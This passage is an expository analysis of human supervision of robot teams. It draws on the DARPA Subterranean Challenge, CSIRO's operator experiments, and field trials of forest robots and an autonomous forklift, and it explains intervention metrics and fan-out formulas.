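CERBERUS's robots did not divide work among themselves. Each one acted only on its own observations and the supervisor's input, not on what the other robots had found. The supervisor therefore had to divide the work manually, whereas CSIRO used bidding.

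At the team's first two events, the supervisor worked at several computers, with separate ones for different robots and for the map. Tranzatto and colleagues attribute a significant share of the mistakes in those runs to the operator, and blame pressure, the number of computers and a lack of practice in unfamiliar places. For the final, the team put everything on one computer with two main windows. One showed the combined map, the last known position of every robot, what each was doing and the artifact reports. The supervisor used the other to send commands to a single selected robot.

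The commands described tasks, and most left the route to the robot. The supervisor could draw a box and tell a robot to explore inside it, send it to the edge of the explored area to continue from there, or call it home. He could also set a waypoint, which the team regarded as a last resort. In the first preliminary run, for example, a robot would not start down a long flight of stairs because its laser scanner could not detect the bottom steps, so the supervisor used a waypoint to send it down.

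For exploration beyond radio range, the supervisor set a time limit, which in the final was between 5 and 13 minutes. When the time was up, the robot turned back, so it could be away for about twice the limit. He then looked at its reports and its new map and gave it another task. Tranzatto and colleagues believe these short trips worked better than sending robots away for most of the hour would have, because they gave the supervisor regular chances to use what the robots had found. They did not test the alternative, and they acknowledge that short trips made more work for the supervisor.

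Each time the supervisor selected a different robot, he had to request its map or sensor data and wait, sometimes for several seconds, before he could choose a goal. One robot also sent 30 reports of carbon dioxide in five minutes, because the team had set the detection threshold at half the level DARPA had specified. The supervisor had to go through them one by one while controlling the other robots, and he scored nothing between the 15th and 33rd minutes. The team concluded that a single window for commands, map and reports would have reduced his workload.

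CERBERUS and CSIRO finished level and used different machines, radios and detection software, so their results don't show whether robots or a supervisor should assign the tasks. Assigning the robots himself seems to have taken more of the CERBERUS supervisor's attention, but he always knew where he had sent each one. CSIRO's supervisor saved some of that attention but had to predict how the auction would turn out.

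### Copilot: help with the checklist

Supervisors also spend time on routine jobs, such as starting software, checking sensors and getting each robot to the entrance. Team CoSTAR, led by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, built an assistant called Copilot to take over much of this work. In earlier events, a team member with a paper checklist told the supervisor what to do next. After the number of people allowed in the staging area fell from ten to five, the team wanted software to do that job.

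*Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions of its copilot software. The first listed the tasks in order, but the supervisor still had to start most of them, do parts of them by hand and confirm that they had worked. The supervisor no longer had to remember the list, but had another program to click through. The engineers concluded that this version shifted the workload instead of reducing it.

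The second version of Copilot carried out many of the tasks itself. For each task, it stored the expected duration, the earliest start, the latest end and which other tasks had to come first. Setting up and launching four robots involved about 60 tasks. A planning program arranged them into a schedule, which it revised about every 1.5 seconds and whenever a task ran late or the supervisor changed strategy. If no schedule could meet all the deadlines, Copilot relaxed some of them and, in critical cases, alerted the supervisor.

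Copilot checked that conditions were right before starting a task and checked the result afterwards. If a task failed, Copilot retried it several times before alerting the supervisor, who could investigate or order another attempt. A person still had to press the power button on each robot, and only the supervisor could give the final go-ahead to send one into the course.

To evaluate the system, Kaufmann and colleagues reviewed screen recordings and log files from CoSTAR's three runs at the 2021 finals and compared them with the team's runs in February 2020, before it had Copilot. In the first 2021 run, six robots entered the course in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. In the other two, the first three robots also entered at a rate of at least one per minute. In 2020, the team needed more than five and a half minutes per robot on average. At that pace, launching six robots would have taken over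 half an hour, and because robots could enter only after the mission clock had started, this would have reduced the time left to search.

The gain is large, but it can't all be credited to Copilot, because the team had also replaced its interface and spent another year and a half developing the whole system. The comparison also covers only a handful of runs, and the researchers left measuring the supervisor's workload for later work. CoSTAR finished fifth in the final with 13 points, but this is little evidence of how well Copilot worked, since its main job was to get the robots started, and a quick launch is a small part of a good mission.

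The new interface also cut the time the supervisor needed to check each artifact report from about 90 seconds to about 15. Checks had been slow partly because the supervisor had to compare pictures and positions in separate programs and type in corrections. The redesign put both in one place. The team used the time saved to send the supervisor nearly six times as many uncertain detections, so the total time spent on reports stayed about the same.

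### Calling a play

Another way to command several robots is to call a plan they already know. The human-factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman compared this to team sports, where players practise a set of plays and a captain calls one by name. A play has a fixed outline and details that the operator can change. An operator might call "search and return" and leave everything else to the robots, or also specify the area, the time limit and which robots should go. The operator chooses how much to specify based on the time available and the importance of the details.

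Some of the commands described above are already simple plays. One is CERBERUS's timed exploration, with the box and the time limit as its details. Another is CSIRO's command to drop a relay, which makes the robot drive to the chosen spot, release the relay, and move away to avoid hitting it.

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme applied the same idea to swarms of up to 250 small aircraft and ground vehicles in cities. Nobody can instruct that many robots individually, so the operator chooses a tactic, such as surrounding a building, and the software selects the robots and assigns each one a task.

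Plays have to be written in advance, and CSIRO's supervisor met a situation in the final that would have been hard to anticipate. A tracked vehicle needed to reach a large cavern, but with a drone on its back it was too tall for the cave passage. There seemed to be another route through the tunnel section, but a barrier had closed there, and the other tracked vehicle had broken down and was blocking the only alternative. The supervisor drove the vehicle to a smaller chamber, launched the drone there to get it off the vehicle's back, and then drove on through the cave. A library of plays is most useful if the operator can also use parts of a play separately.

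Plain-language instructions could give the operator more flexibility. A large language model can turn a sentence such as "search the offices first and keep off the rails" into commands the robots already accept, in this case a priority region and a fence. Plain language would be most useful for instructions with several parts, since drawing one box on a map is probably quicker than describing it.

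The model may misinterpret the supervisor's instructions. Software can automatically reject some mistakes, such as a command for a robot that isn't on the mission or a region outside the map, but it can't catch a valid command that differs from what the supervisor meant. If the model puts the region over the wrong corridor, the robots will search that corridor and nothing in their behaviour will look wrong. The safest arrangement is to draw the model's interpretation on the map and have the supervisor approve it before any robot moves.

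### When the result is hard to foresee

These methods all save the supervisor effort by leaving decisions to the robots, but the supervisor can't always predict those decisions. In the invented example, the supervisor wanted robots to search the offices and may not have realised that this would leave none in the tunnel.

Even expert operators can find the robots' behaviour hard to understand. Robinson and colleagues interviewed the two operators in their experiments with CSIRO's system, each of whom had taken part in about 100 earlier runs. After watching the robots work alone, both said they trusted the robots more and thought them more competent. But they also said that the robots' behaviour was not always transparent or understandable, even when a mission had gone well. Two people are a very small sample, but less experienced operators are unlikely to find the robots easier to understand.

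Sometimes the problem is how parts of the software interact. One of CERBERUS's robots reached a gap between two construction cones that was too narrow for it. The program that chose where to explore planned a route through the gap, and the program that controlled the robot's steps rejected it. The exploration program was not notified of the rejection, so it produced the same plan several times, which slowed the mission. A supervisor who had told the robot to explore that section would have seen it hesitate in front of an open gap, with nothing in the command to explain why.

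The simplest remedy is to show the supervisor what each robot is about to do. CSIRO's interface could draw a robot's planned route through all the tasks on its list, so the supervisor could see that B was about to leave the tunnel and cancel the change if necessary. The map also showed the priority regions and shaded the routes they affected, which made a forgotten region easier to spot.

To understand why a robot is avoiding an area, the supervisor needs to see how the robot rates the ground, which a planned route doesn't show. CoSTAR's redesigned interface left out the maps of how risky each robot rated its surroundings, and in the final the supervisor temporarily went back to the older program to see them. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that these maps are valuable when something unexpected happens. Since they would clutter the screen in ordinary use, a good compromise might be to keep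 them one click away.

No display can show the current plan of a robot that is out of contact. CERBERUS's map gave each robot's last reported position, which hid a serious problem in the final. A barrier closed in front of one ANYmal in the tunnel section. The robot failed to get past and tried to retrace its steps, but that route was also blocked. Only the supervisor could cancel the command to retrace, and he had no link to the robot, so he never realised that it was still working but trapped. It stayed there for the rest of the run. The same thing happened to a second ANYmal, but it was within radio range, so the supervisor was able to stop the manoeuvre and send it to explore another area.

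CSIRO's interface handled missing information a little better. A coloured ring around each robot showed the quality of its connection and how much of its data had not yet reached the base, so the supervisor could tell how far to trust the display. The ring would not have freed the trapped ANYmal, because the robot itself had to be changed so that it could abandon a command after failing for long enough.

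Supervisors can also choose commands that limit the consequences of a surprise. A box keeps a robot within a known area even if it makes unexpected decisions, and a time limit sets when a healthy robot should report back. CSIRO's drones accepted three kinds of waypoint for a similar reason. The supervisor could give an exact point in space when the drone had to enter a small opening, or a point on the floor plan when the height didn't matter. The supervisor could also give a flat surface, which the drone could reach at any point, to send it in a general direction such as down a tunnel.

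Practice helps too, because a supervisor who has watched the robots make hundreds of decisions can predict more of them. CSIRO's team ran test sessions roughly once a week. CERBERUS held at least one mock mission underground every month, each time in a different place so that neither the robots nor the people got used to one site. It also trained two people as supervisors in the year before the final.

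## What do human interventions add to a mission?

MARBLE's run in the 2021 final offers unusually good evidence of how much a supervisor's commands contribute to a mission, because Biggie and colleagues published the time and purpose of every takeover, along with a history of each artifact their robots came near. CSIRO's researchers came closer to measuring this contribution directly by running missions on the same courses with and without an operator's commands.

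### Eighteen minutes of driving

Riley took manual control five times after launching his robots. The team had two Spots, D01 and D02, and two Huskies, H01 and H02.

| Start | Robot | Seconds | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:02 | D02 | 240 | Get through a narrow cave passage | Succeeded and led to 2 points |
| 21:54 | D01 | 598 | Get through dense fog in the tunnel section | Succeeded and led to 6 points |
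| 35:04 | H02 | 24 | Keep the robot from leaving the course | Robot stayed on the course, no points |
| 39:24 | D02 | 200 | Go down the stairs by the subway platform | Failed |
| 49:40 | H01 | 21 | Keep the robot from leaving the course | Robot stayed on the course, no points |

The five takeovers lasted 1,083 seconds in total, or just over 18 minutes. That is 30% of Riley's hour, but only roughly 10% of the robots' combined time of about 176 minutes. D02 was on the course for 60 minutes and H01 for 49. D01 worked for 38 minutes before it fell, and H02 for 29 before its hardware failed.

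Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. A team estimating how busy its supervisor will be should use the 30% and add the time Riley spent driving robots through the entrance, which was nearly three minutes of the hour. The 10% measures how much the robots relied on manual driving.

The number of interventions is less clear than the time they took. Biggie and colleagues count only the five takeovers, but Riley also ordered H02 to drop two relays and told D01 to go home three times while he was driving it through the fog. If each of those commands changed what a robot would have done, he intervened ten times. Teams that publish a count should therefore explain what they included.

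Two of the takeovers produced all the points. Biggie and Heckman call the drives through the cave passage and the fog the critical interventions, and say those 14 minutes significantly increased the area explored. After the drive through the fog, D01 explored most of the tunnel section, which D02 had not reached.

### Tracing the points

Biggie and colleagues contradict themselves about how many points each drive earned. In their text, the cave passage earned two points and the fog six, but their table of interventions reverses these numbers. Their notes on individual artifacts show that the text is right.

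The two cave points came from a rope, which Riley saw in the camera pictures while driving, and a helmet in the cavern beyond the passage, which he found near the end of the run by looking through stored pictures. The fog drive led to six objects. Riley saw a fire extinguisher on the way through, and after he handed back control, D01 came across a drill, a second fire extinguisher, a cube, a backpack and another rope. He submitted those five within three minutes.

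The team also sorted its 18 points by who identified each artifact. Eleven came from the robots' own reports, which Riley only had to approve. Two came from robot reports whose positions he corrected, and he found the other five himself in the camera pictures. Together with the record of interventions, these counts separate the value of steering the robots from the value of checking what they found.

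| How the artifact was scored | After the cave or fog drive | Without either drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's own report | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Robot's report with a corrected position | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Found by Riley in camera pictures | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Riley found five artifacts in pictures. Four were in places a robot had reached because he drove it there. The fifth was a mannequin, which two robots later reported correctly on their own. If Riley had only approved reports, without steering, correcting positions or searching the pictures, the same robots would have scored about 8 points.

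That estimate underrates the robots because it assumes they would have found nothing else in the time Riley spent steering them. When he drove D01 into the tunnel section, its planner had chosen a route towards part of the urban section that no robot had seen, and nobody knows what it would have found there. Riley also saw the fire extinguisher from the fog a second time, in D02's pictures at the end of the run, so he could have scored it without the drive. Eight points is therefore the most the two drives can have added. Without those eight, MARBLE would have finished fifth instead of third.

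The value of a takeover also depends on what the software can't do. Biggie and Heckman suggest that D01 might have got through the fog by itself if its software had recognised it as fog. Ten minutes of skilled driving might then have added nothing. These figures come from robots used in 2021, so a team with better software should expect different ones.

### Correcting the robots' reports

Correcting positions earned fewer points than driving but took much less time. Cell phones and cubes gave off radio signals, and a robot that picked up a strong enough signal reported its own location as the object's, even though the object could be well over 5 metres away.

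In one case, D01 and D02 both reported the same cube, with errors of about 11 and 9 metres, and neither report scored. Riley took 22 seconds after the second miss to estimate a third position from the two failed ones, and his estimate was less than 2 metres from the cube. He estimated a cell phone's position in a similar way after three failed reports.

The method didn't always work. D01 reported another cube about 8 metres from its true position, at the top of a steep slope beside the main cave corridor. Riley tried two positions nearby, but the first was 12 metres off and the second 20. With only one robot's report, he had little basis for deciding which way to move the marker. The mistakes did the team no harm, because it used only 34 of its permitted reports.

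### What the driving cost

While Riley drove one robot, he had little attention left for the others or for their reports. During the ten minutes in the fog, he submitted only one report, for the fire extinguisher he had seen on the way. He spent over three minutes trying to get D02 down the stairs and failed. D01 slipped and fell in the cave 22 seconds into that attempt, though Riley probably could not have prevented the fall. He submitted no reports between 38:47 and 45:18.

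Three artifacts appeared in the data that reached Riley's computer, but he never scored them. The team blames his workload for all three.

- About 20 minutes into the run, D01 stood still for 33 seconds and sent pictures that showed an air vent. Riley had turned to the other robots and never looked at the pictures.
- D01 also sent pictures of a helmet near the tunnel junction in the cave section, and he didn't have time to review them.
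- Seven minutes before the end, D02 reported another vent, only 1.24 metres from its true position. Riley didn't notice the report, partly because the display did little to draw attention to it.

Those three artifacts were worth more points than the cave drive had gained. The operator missed the point for the vent that D02 reported because his screen was crowded and he had many other tasks, not because he was driving a robot. A clearer alert might have gained him that point without any improvement to the robots.

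Reviewing images can be as valuable as steering. In the last five minutes, Riley went through stored pictures and found the helmet in the cavern, which gave MARBLE its final point. He already had the picture and needed only the time to look at it.

### Missions with and without an operator

A record of one run can't show how the robots would have scored without the interventions. Robinson and colleagues approached that question in two steps.

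The first analysis covered four one-hour runs in caves at Chillagoe in Queensland, where CSIRO's team had staged its own event after DARPA cancelled the official one because of the pandemic. The operators drove robots by hand for a total of 8.65 minutes, or 3.6% of the four hours, mainly to send them into new areas. The robots travelled 2,425 metres, and the team found 16 of the 44 artifacts. Ground robots detected 14 of them, and the operator identified the other two by inspecting the map.

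Robinson and colleagues credit the operators' directions with two extra detections. However, all four runs scored four points, including the one in which the robots were active for the shortest time and travelled the least, so the final scores show no clear benefit from steering. None of the runs excluded the operator, and with such small scores, one lucky find would make a large difference. Because the operators were involved so little, the researchers thought the robots might be able to manage alone, and designed an experiment to test this.

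The experiment consisted of 12 half-hour missions over three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. Each day, the researchers used fences, barriers and barrels to create a different course, and hid 16 artifacts on it. Two expert operators took turns. In each turn, the operator ran one mission in which he could intervene as he liked, then supervised another on the same course in which he couldn't steer the robots. Most missions used two tracked vehicles and one Spot, but one pair had a second Spot.

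| Measure | Operator could intervene | Robots chose their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Artifacts scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

The teams scored 11% more artifacts, covered 11% more ground and travelled 14% further with an operator's commands than without them. Operators used manual control for only about two minutes per mission on average, and not at all in at least one mission. They influenced the missions mostly through directed autonomy.

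The difference in safety events means very little, because the autonomous missions had only one more than the missions with an operator in control. With an operator, safety observers stopped one robot on a steep ramp, and another fell into a ditch. In the autonomous missions, one robot caught on some equipment, one fell, and one pulled at temporary fencing. Robinson and colleagues report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 without. Those intervals look about twice as long as they should be. Nineteen half-hour robot runs come to 570 robot-minutes in each condition, which gives one event per 285 minutes with an operator and one per 190 without.

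Operators also reported a heavier workload when they could intervene. On NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, they reported significantly higher mental, physical and time demands, and more effort, but did not rate their own performance differently. One operator found the autonomous missions less stressful but more frustrating, because he could see problems he wasn't allowed to fix. He also said he could leave much of the worry about safety to the observers who followed the robots. A supervisor on a real mission has no such observers and would probably feel more strain.

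### Where the gap came from

Comparing each mission with its match on the same course shows that the benefit was less consistent than it appears from the totals.

| Missions | Course | Operator could intervene | Robots chose their own tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 and 6 | 2 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 9 and 10 | 3 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
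| 11 and 12 | 3 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Total | | 90 | 79 | 11 |

The autonomous scores add up to 79, but Robinson and colleagues give 81. The difference seems to come from two artifacts at the end of Mission 8. The robots detected one of them 31 seconds before time ran out and the other 44 seconds after. The operator confirmed both too late, and the researchers write that neither scored, but a total of 81 has to include them.

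Whichever total is right, Missions 5 and 6 account for most of the difference. In Mission 6, a narrow gap held the robots up. According to the operator, a robot got past it but didn't continue because the software generated no new task on the far side. He thought a short manual drive or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. After finding the sixth artifact, the robots took almost 13 minutes to find the seventh and last. They also lost time when a safety observer stopped a tracked vehicle that had got too close to the fencing.

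Without that pair, the operators lead by only 76 points to 72. Half the pairs ended level. If intervening made no difference, the other three would still all favour the same side one time in four. The experiment is therefore too small to show that an operator usually raises the score.

Missions 7 and 8 weaken the case further. They used the same course as Missions 5 and 6, but the robots scored 14 on their own. Two autonomous missions on the same course differed by seven points, as much as the biggest difference between an autonomous mission and its matched mission. Chance had a large effect on whether the robots got stuck.

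Even so, dismissing Mission 6 as bad luck would be wrong, because robots do get stuck, and a person who can free them protects the mission from its worst outcomes. The lowest score was 14 with an operator and 7 without one. A rescue team might reasonably care more about the lowest score than about the average.

The detection times also suggest that an operator is most useful late in a search. In Mission 4, the robots found 13 artifacts in 13 minutes and 23 seconds, about two minutes faster than in the matching mission with an operator. They found nothing in the remaining 16 and a half minutes, whereas the operator's team went on to find all 16 artifacts. In Mission 10, the robots searched small corners while a stretch of tunnel stayed unexplored, and the operator said he would have sent a vehicle to the tunnel. The robots did well early in a search, when almost any direction led somewhere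 new, but were worse at recognising which areas they had missed.

The course limited how much an operator could add. Three or four robots could search nearly all of it in half an hour, and half the missions scored at least 15 out of 16, so a good command often only saved time. In Mission 1, the team detected its 15th artifact after 18.5 minutes, compared with more than 27 in the matching autonomous mission, but both missions ended with the same score. In Missions 11 and 12, the robots without an operator found all 16 artifacts about four minutes sooner. MARBLE's robots left much of the DARPA course unsearched, so Riley had far more to gain by opening up a new area.

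Several features of the design make the result harder to interpret.

The mission with interventions always came first. By the second mission, the operator had seen the course and many of the artifacts, which made it easier to check reports quickly. In the autonomous missions, he took an average of 31 seconds to score a report after reviewing it, compared with 1 minute 41 seconds when he could intervene. Some of that difference must come from having fewer other things to do, but the fixed order makes it impossible to tell how much. The order could also have hurt the autonomous missions if the robots were more worn by then. Alternating the order would have dealt with both problems.

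In the first mission, operators could also gain points without steering the robots, by correcting the type or position of an artifact, as Riley did. In the autonomous missions, they could only accept or reject each report as it stood. One operator said he had corrected at least one position in Mission 1 and thought that point would have been impossible without him. In Mission 4, he saw a picture of an artifact that the detection software had missed, but he could not report it. Part of the gap may therefore come from operators checking artifacts rather than intervening in what the robots did.

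Both operators knew the robots and the test site very well, so a less experienced person might have gained less from intervening, or done more harm.

The evidence from MARBLE and CSIRO is more consistent than the numbers suggest. Riley's drives led to 8 of 18 points, while CSIRO's operators gained about 11 in 90. But the MARBLE figure counts every point that followed a drive, including any the robots might have scored anyway. The CSIRO figure comes from a comparison with autonomous missions, which largely avoids this problem. In both cases, most of the benefit came from getting robots past a few obstacles that their software couldn't handle.

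### Why operators stepped in, and what watching taught them

Robinson and colleagues interviewed the operators for about ten minutes after each mission. The operators said that some of their interventions relied on knowledge the robots lacked. They sent robots to promising areas first, chose the Spot for tunnels with many side branches, and kept other robots out of a dangerous play area once one had searched it. They also liked to send a second robot after the first in case one broke down, although the autonomous robots often managed without a backup.

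Operators also intervened to save time. The software took time to plan, and it slowed the robot down when the robot strayed from its planned path. An operator with a good radio link could avoid both delays by driving the robot manually. In Mission 5, one operator realised late that the team had missed a branch of the course. He set a waypoint there, decided the robot was too slow, and drove it himself as fast as he could. He still ran out of time, and checking the map earlier would have helped him more than driving faster. He suspected that the two artifacts he never found were in that branch.

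Operators also intervened for reasons that had little to do with the robots' needs. One said that "panic" made him switch to driving by hand. The other noticed that he wanted to intervene more on a day when trouble with the robots had put him in a bad mood, though he thought the harder course might also have been a reason. A log of interventions is therefore partly a record of the operator's state of mind, and an intervention does not prove that the robot needed help.

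Particular missions led the operators to trust the robots more. One operator had expected the robots' routes to leave them too little time to cover the course, and was surprised when they finished. After Mission 8, he said his interventions would have saved only a little time, and that he should leave the robots alone unless there was a clear reason to step in. He thought the robots in Mission 12 had done exactly what he would have done. He also recommended that new operators watch autonomous missions before running their own.

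The operators' confidence tended to follow the results. They were most impressed by missions in which the robots scored as well as the operators had, and were more critical after Missions 6 and 10. Both men expected to intervene less in future, but the researchers didn't test whether they did. If trust rises after a few good missions, it could rise too far, particularly on a course where the next narrow gap might stop the robots for the rest of the run.

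Being unable to intervene also made the operators' assumptions easier to check. In Mission 2, one operator watched a Spot walk into a grassy area and fall. He said he would have moved it away, but he wasn't certain that would have prevented the fall. In ordinary missions, an operator who steers a robot away from danger never learns whether it would have fallen, and may conclude that it needed him even if it would have been fine. Letting robots continue where a mistake would do little harm seems a sensible way to find out whether they need help.

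### When stepping in does harm

The clearest example of harm from intervention comes from a cave run outside the 12 missions. The operators did not trust the robots' software, so they took over to protect the mission. They made robots roll over and damaged their hardware. One of the operators later cited the incident to Robinson and colleagues as a reason to trust the autonomy more. He gave no details of the terrain, so it is unclear whether the robots would have got through by themselves.

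This problem is familiar in remote driving, where the driver sees the ground through a camera with a limited view and may not know how far the robot is leaning. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research on disaster robots in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. This suggests that taking manual control adds risks, even when it removes the one the operator was worried about. However, the figure should not be applied directly to loosely supervised robots, because people have usually driven disaster robots by remote control and so had many more chances to make mistakes.

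Waypoints and priority regions avoid most of this danger because the robot still controls its own footing. An operator can still send it to the wrong place, however well it follows the instruction. That can waste as much time as getting stuck, and it is harder to notice than a robot that has fallen over.

Operators can also take over too early. In Mission 7, one operator took control from the software that guides robots through narrow doorways because he thought it was wasting time. In Mission 8, which had the same score of 14, he watched the robots handle the same course by themselves and said he would probably have done more damage by taking over.

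## How many robots can one person supervise?

A supervisor with one robot loses little by taking over too often, but with several robots, every takeover leaves the others unattended. The number of robots one person can handle therefore depends on how often they need help and how long helping them takes. Field teams publish figures for both, but they count differently, and a system that looks excellent on one measure can look poor on another.

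### Four measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of time under manual control | Manual time ÷ operating time |
| Interventions per hour | Number of interventions ÷ operating hours |
| Mean time between interventions | Operating time ÷ number of interventions |
| Mean distance between interventions | Distance travelled ÷ number of interventions |

Interventions per hour and mean time between interventions contain the same information, since four interventions an hour is one every 15 minutes. The share of time under manual control also depends on how long each intervention lasts, so two robots with the same share can need very different numbers of interventions. A robot that needs a five-second correction every minute and one that needs five minutes of driving once an hour both spend about 8% of their time under manual control. But the corrections would interrupt the supervisor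 60 times an hour and make it hard to do anything else, while the single drive would leave 55 minutes free.

Two field systems, both described in 2025, show how much this matters in practice.

### Legged robots in forests

*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu et al., 2025) reports 16 missions in Finland, Switzerland and the UK between May 2023 and July 2024. An operator outlined a plot on a map, and the software planned a back-and-forth route across it. An ANYmal robot then walked the route and scanned the trees. A safety operator followed with a remote control and took over when the robot was about to hit something or could not find a way forward.

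The robots walked autonomously for about 90% of the mission time. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds and moved the robot less than 5 metres, but they were frequent. The team's mission table adds up to 67 interventions in 170 minutes, or one every two and a half minutes, averaging about 15 seconds each.

The safety operators sent commands in short bursts, so the researchers counted all commands within a ten-second window as one intervention. Counting each command separately would have given a higher total for the same missions.

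The researchers also calculated mean time between interventions a little differently from the table above, by averaging the lengths of the stretches in which the robot walked by itself. Three missions had no interventions, so each counts as a single stretch of seven to eight minutes, the length of the mission, although the robot might have continued for much longer. Short missions therefore limit how high this mean can be.

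Time and distance between interventions also did not always rank missions the same way. On one Finnish mission, the robot averaged 114 seconds and 39 metres between interventions. On a different plot the next day, it averaged 100 seconds and 51 metres, covering more distance in less time because it moved faster.

Averages also hide that the safety operators tended to intervene often in some parts of a mission and hardly at all in others. In Finland, one robot sank up to its body in a bog, and the team had to end the mission. Judging by the published times, that robot was under manual control for about 29% of the mission, compared with 0% on the best missions.

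These figures apply only to forest that the researchers thought the robot could cross. In June 2024, undergrowth about a metre high kept them out of the plot they had used the previous October, so they chose another. They also changed the robot and its software between campaigns, and they do not claim that autonomy improved over time.

### A forklift on a building site

Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT*, tested an autonomous forklift that moves pallets between the ground and a truck. It handled 84 pallets in 303 minutes of autonomous operation. People intervened 25 times and controlled it manually for 13 minutes. The researchers report 4.8 interventions an hour, which matches these figures if the 13 minutes are added to the 303.

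Most of the manual time went to one intervention, in which an engineer spent ten minutes dealing with a satellite-positioning fault. The other 24 interventions took three minutes altogether, or about seven and a half seconds each.

Cautious collision checks caused roughly two-thirds of the interventions. When the forklift detected a possible obstacle in its path, it stopped instead of steering round it, and waited for someone to check that the way was clear and press a button. Many of these stops happened near the edge of the map, and dust caused others. This helps explain why the forklift needed 5.9 interventions an hour in sunshine but only 2.5 in rain.

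Huemer and colleagues suggest keeping large safety margins around people and moving objects but smaller ones around fixed obstacles. If this removed every unnecessary stop, it could cut the number of interventions by more than half, but it would save at most three of the 13 minutes of manual operation. Preventing the positioning fault would save ten minutes but remove only one intervention. So the measure a team reports can influence which problem it fixes first.

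The table below compares both systems with MARBLE's four robots in the 2021 final, using the takeovers and robot time given earlier. An hour means one robot operating for an hour.

| Measure | Forest robots | Forklift | MARBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under manual control | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Interventions per hour | 24 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Mean time between interventions | 2.5 min | 12.5 min | 35 min |
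| Average length of an intervention | 15 s | 31 s | 3 min 37 s |

The forklift had the lowest share of manual time, and the forest robots tied with MARBLE's. Operators intervened least often with MARBLE's robots and 14 times as often with the forest robots. This doesn't mean MARBLE's robots were 14 times more capable, because a robot with a more attentive supervisor will usually have more interventions. Each forest robot had a person walking behind it who could step in at any moment, while Riley was at the entrance with three other robots to supervise.

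### From neglect time to fan-out

Researchers at Brigham Young University developed the usual method for turning such figures into a number of robots. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must then attend to it to restore acceptable performance.

Suppose a robot works well for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of help. During those 20 minutes, the operator can give four other robots five minutes each before returning to the first one. The operator can therefore handle five robots, a number known as the fan-out:

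fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" counts the robot the operator started with. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* also defines robot attention demand, the share of the operator's attention that one robot takes up. In the example, that share is 5 minutes in every 25, or one fifth. The fan-out is 1 divided by that share.

The fan-out formula doesn't account for how often robots ask for help. If manual driving is the only attention a robot needs, fan-out depends only on the share of time it spends under manual control. The forest robots and MARBLE's robots both spent 10% of their time under manual control, so the formula gives both a fan-out of about ten. But a team of ten forest robots would ask for help every 15 seconds on average, while ten of MARBLE's would ask about every three and a half minutes.

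The difference matters because a supervisor who turns to a robot must first work out what is happening to it, whereas the person walking behind a forest robot already knew. If a remote supervisor needed an extra 15 seconds each time, the forest robots' fan-out would fall from ten to between five and six. MARBLE's would fall only to about nine, since 15 seconds adds little to an intervention of more than three minutes.

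A single rare fault can also greatly change the result. The forklift's fan-out is about 24 with the positioning fault and about 100 without it. Five hours of testing is too little to tell whether that fault would recur every five hours or every fifty, so it is unclear which figure is closer to normal.

Neglect time also depends on what level of performance counts as acceptable. In *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich plot a robot's effectiveness against the time since an operator last attended to it. A teleoperated robot can be very effective, but it becomes useless almost as soon as the operator looks away. A fully autonomous robot has a lower peak effectiveness but maintains it however long the operator ignores it. A robot that follows waypoints falls in between, and its effectiveness declines gradually.

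Neglect time ends where the curve drops below the level the mission requires. A team that only wants a rough map might accept a slow robot for an hour, while a rescue team might not accept it for ten minutes. If a fully autonomous robot's steady performance meets the required level, its neglect time is unlimited and the formula gives an infinite fan-out, but if the mission requires slightly more, the robot is never acceptable without attention.

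Crandall and Goodrich also compare neglect to a communication delay. When an operator turns from one robot to another, the neglected robot must cope as if its link had slowed, so a robot built to work beyond radio range is also easier to supervise as part of a group.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, call this ability to cope neglect tolerance and attribute it to both the robot's autonomy and the interface design. A clearer display can therefore raise fan-out without changing the robot, because the operator needs less time to understand each problem.

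Better autonomy does not always raise fan-out by much. In a search-and-rescue task described in *Plan or not* (2014), people worked with a remote robot while also solving puzzles. Fan-out was 1.66 when the robot could not plan and rose to 2.30 when it could. With the planning robot, participants also had more time for the puzzles and answered them more accurately. But that robot still took up 43% of a person's time, so one person could manage only two such robots.

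Designers still use the formula to choose a fleet size. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, used an equivalent version from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*. This version divides the average interval between required interactions by the average interaction time. In pilot studies, each drone needed its pilot's attention about every 263 seconds. A take-off after charging took about 5 seconds of attention, manual control took 38 seconds, and a new route took 51 seconds.

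Take-offs made up half of these interactions, so the average interaction took between 22 and 28 seconds, and the fan-out was between 9 and 12 drones. Averaging the three times without weighting them by how often each kind of interaction occurs would overstate the average at 31 seconds and understate the fan-out at about 8 drones.

### Why robots have to queue

The simple formula assumes that robots need help one after another, each just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Real robots get into difficulty at unpredictable times, and a person can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two robots need help at once, one has to wait.

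Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

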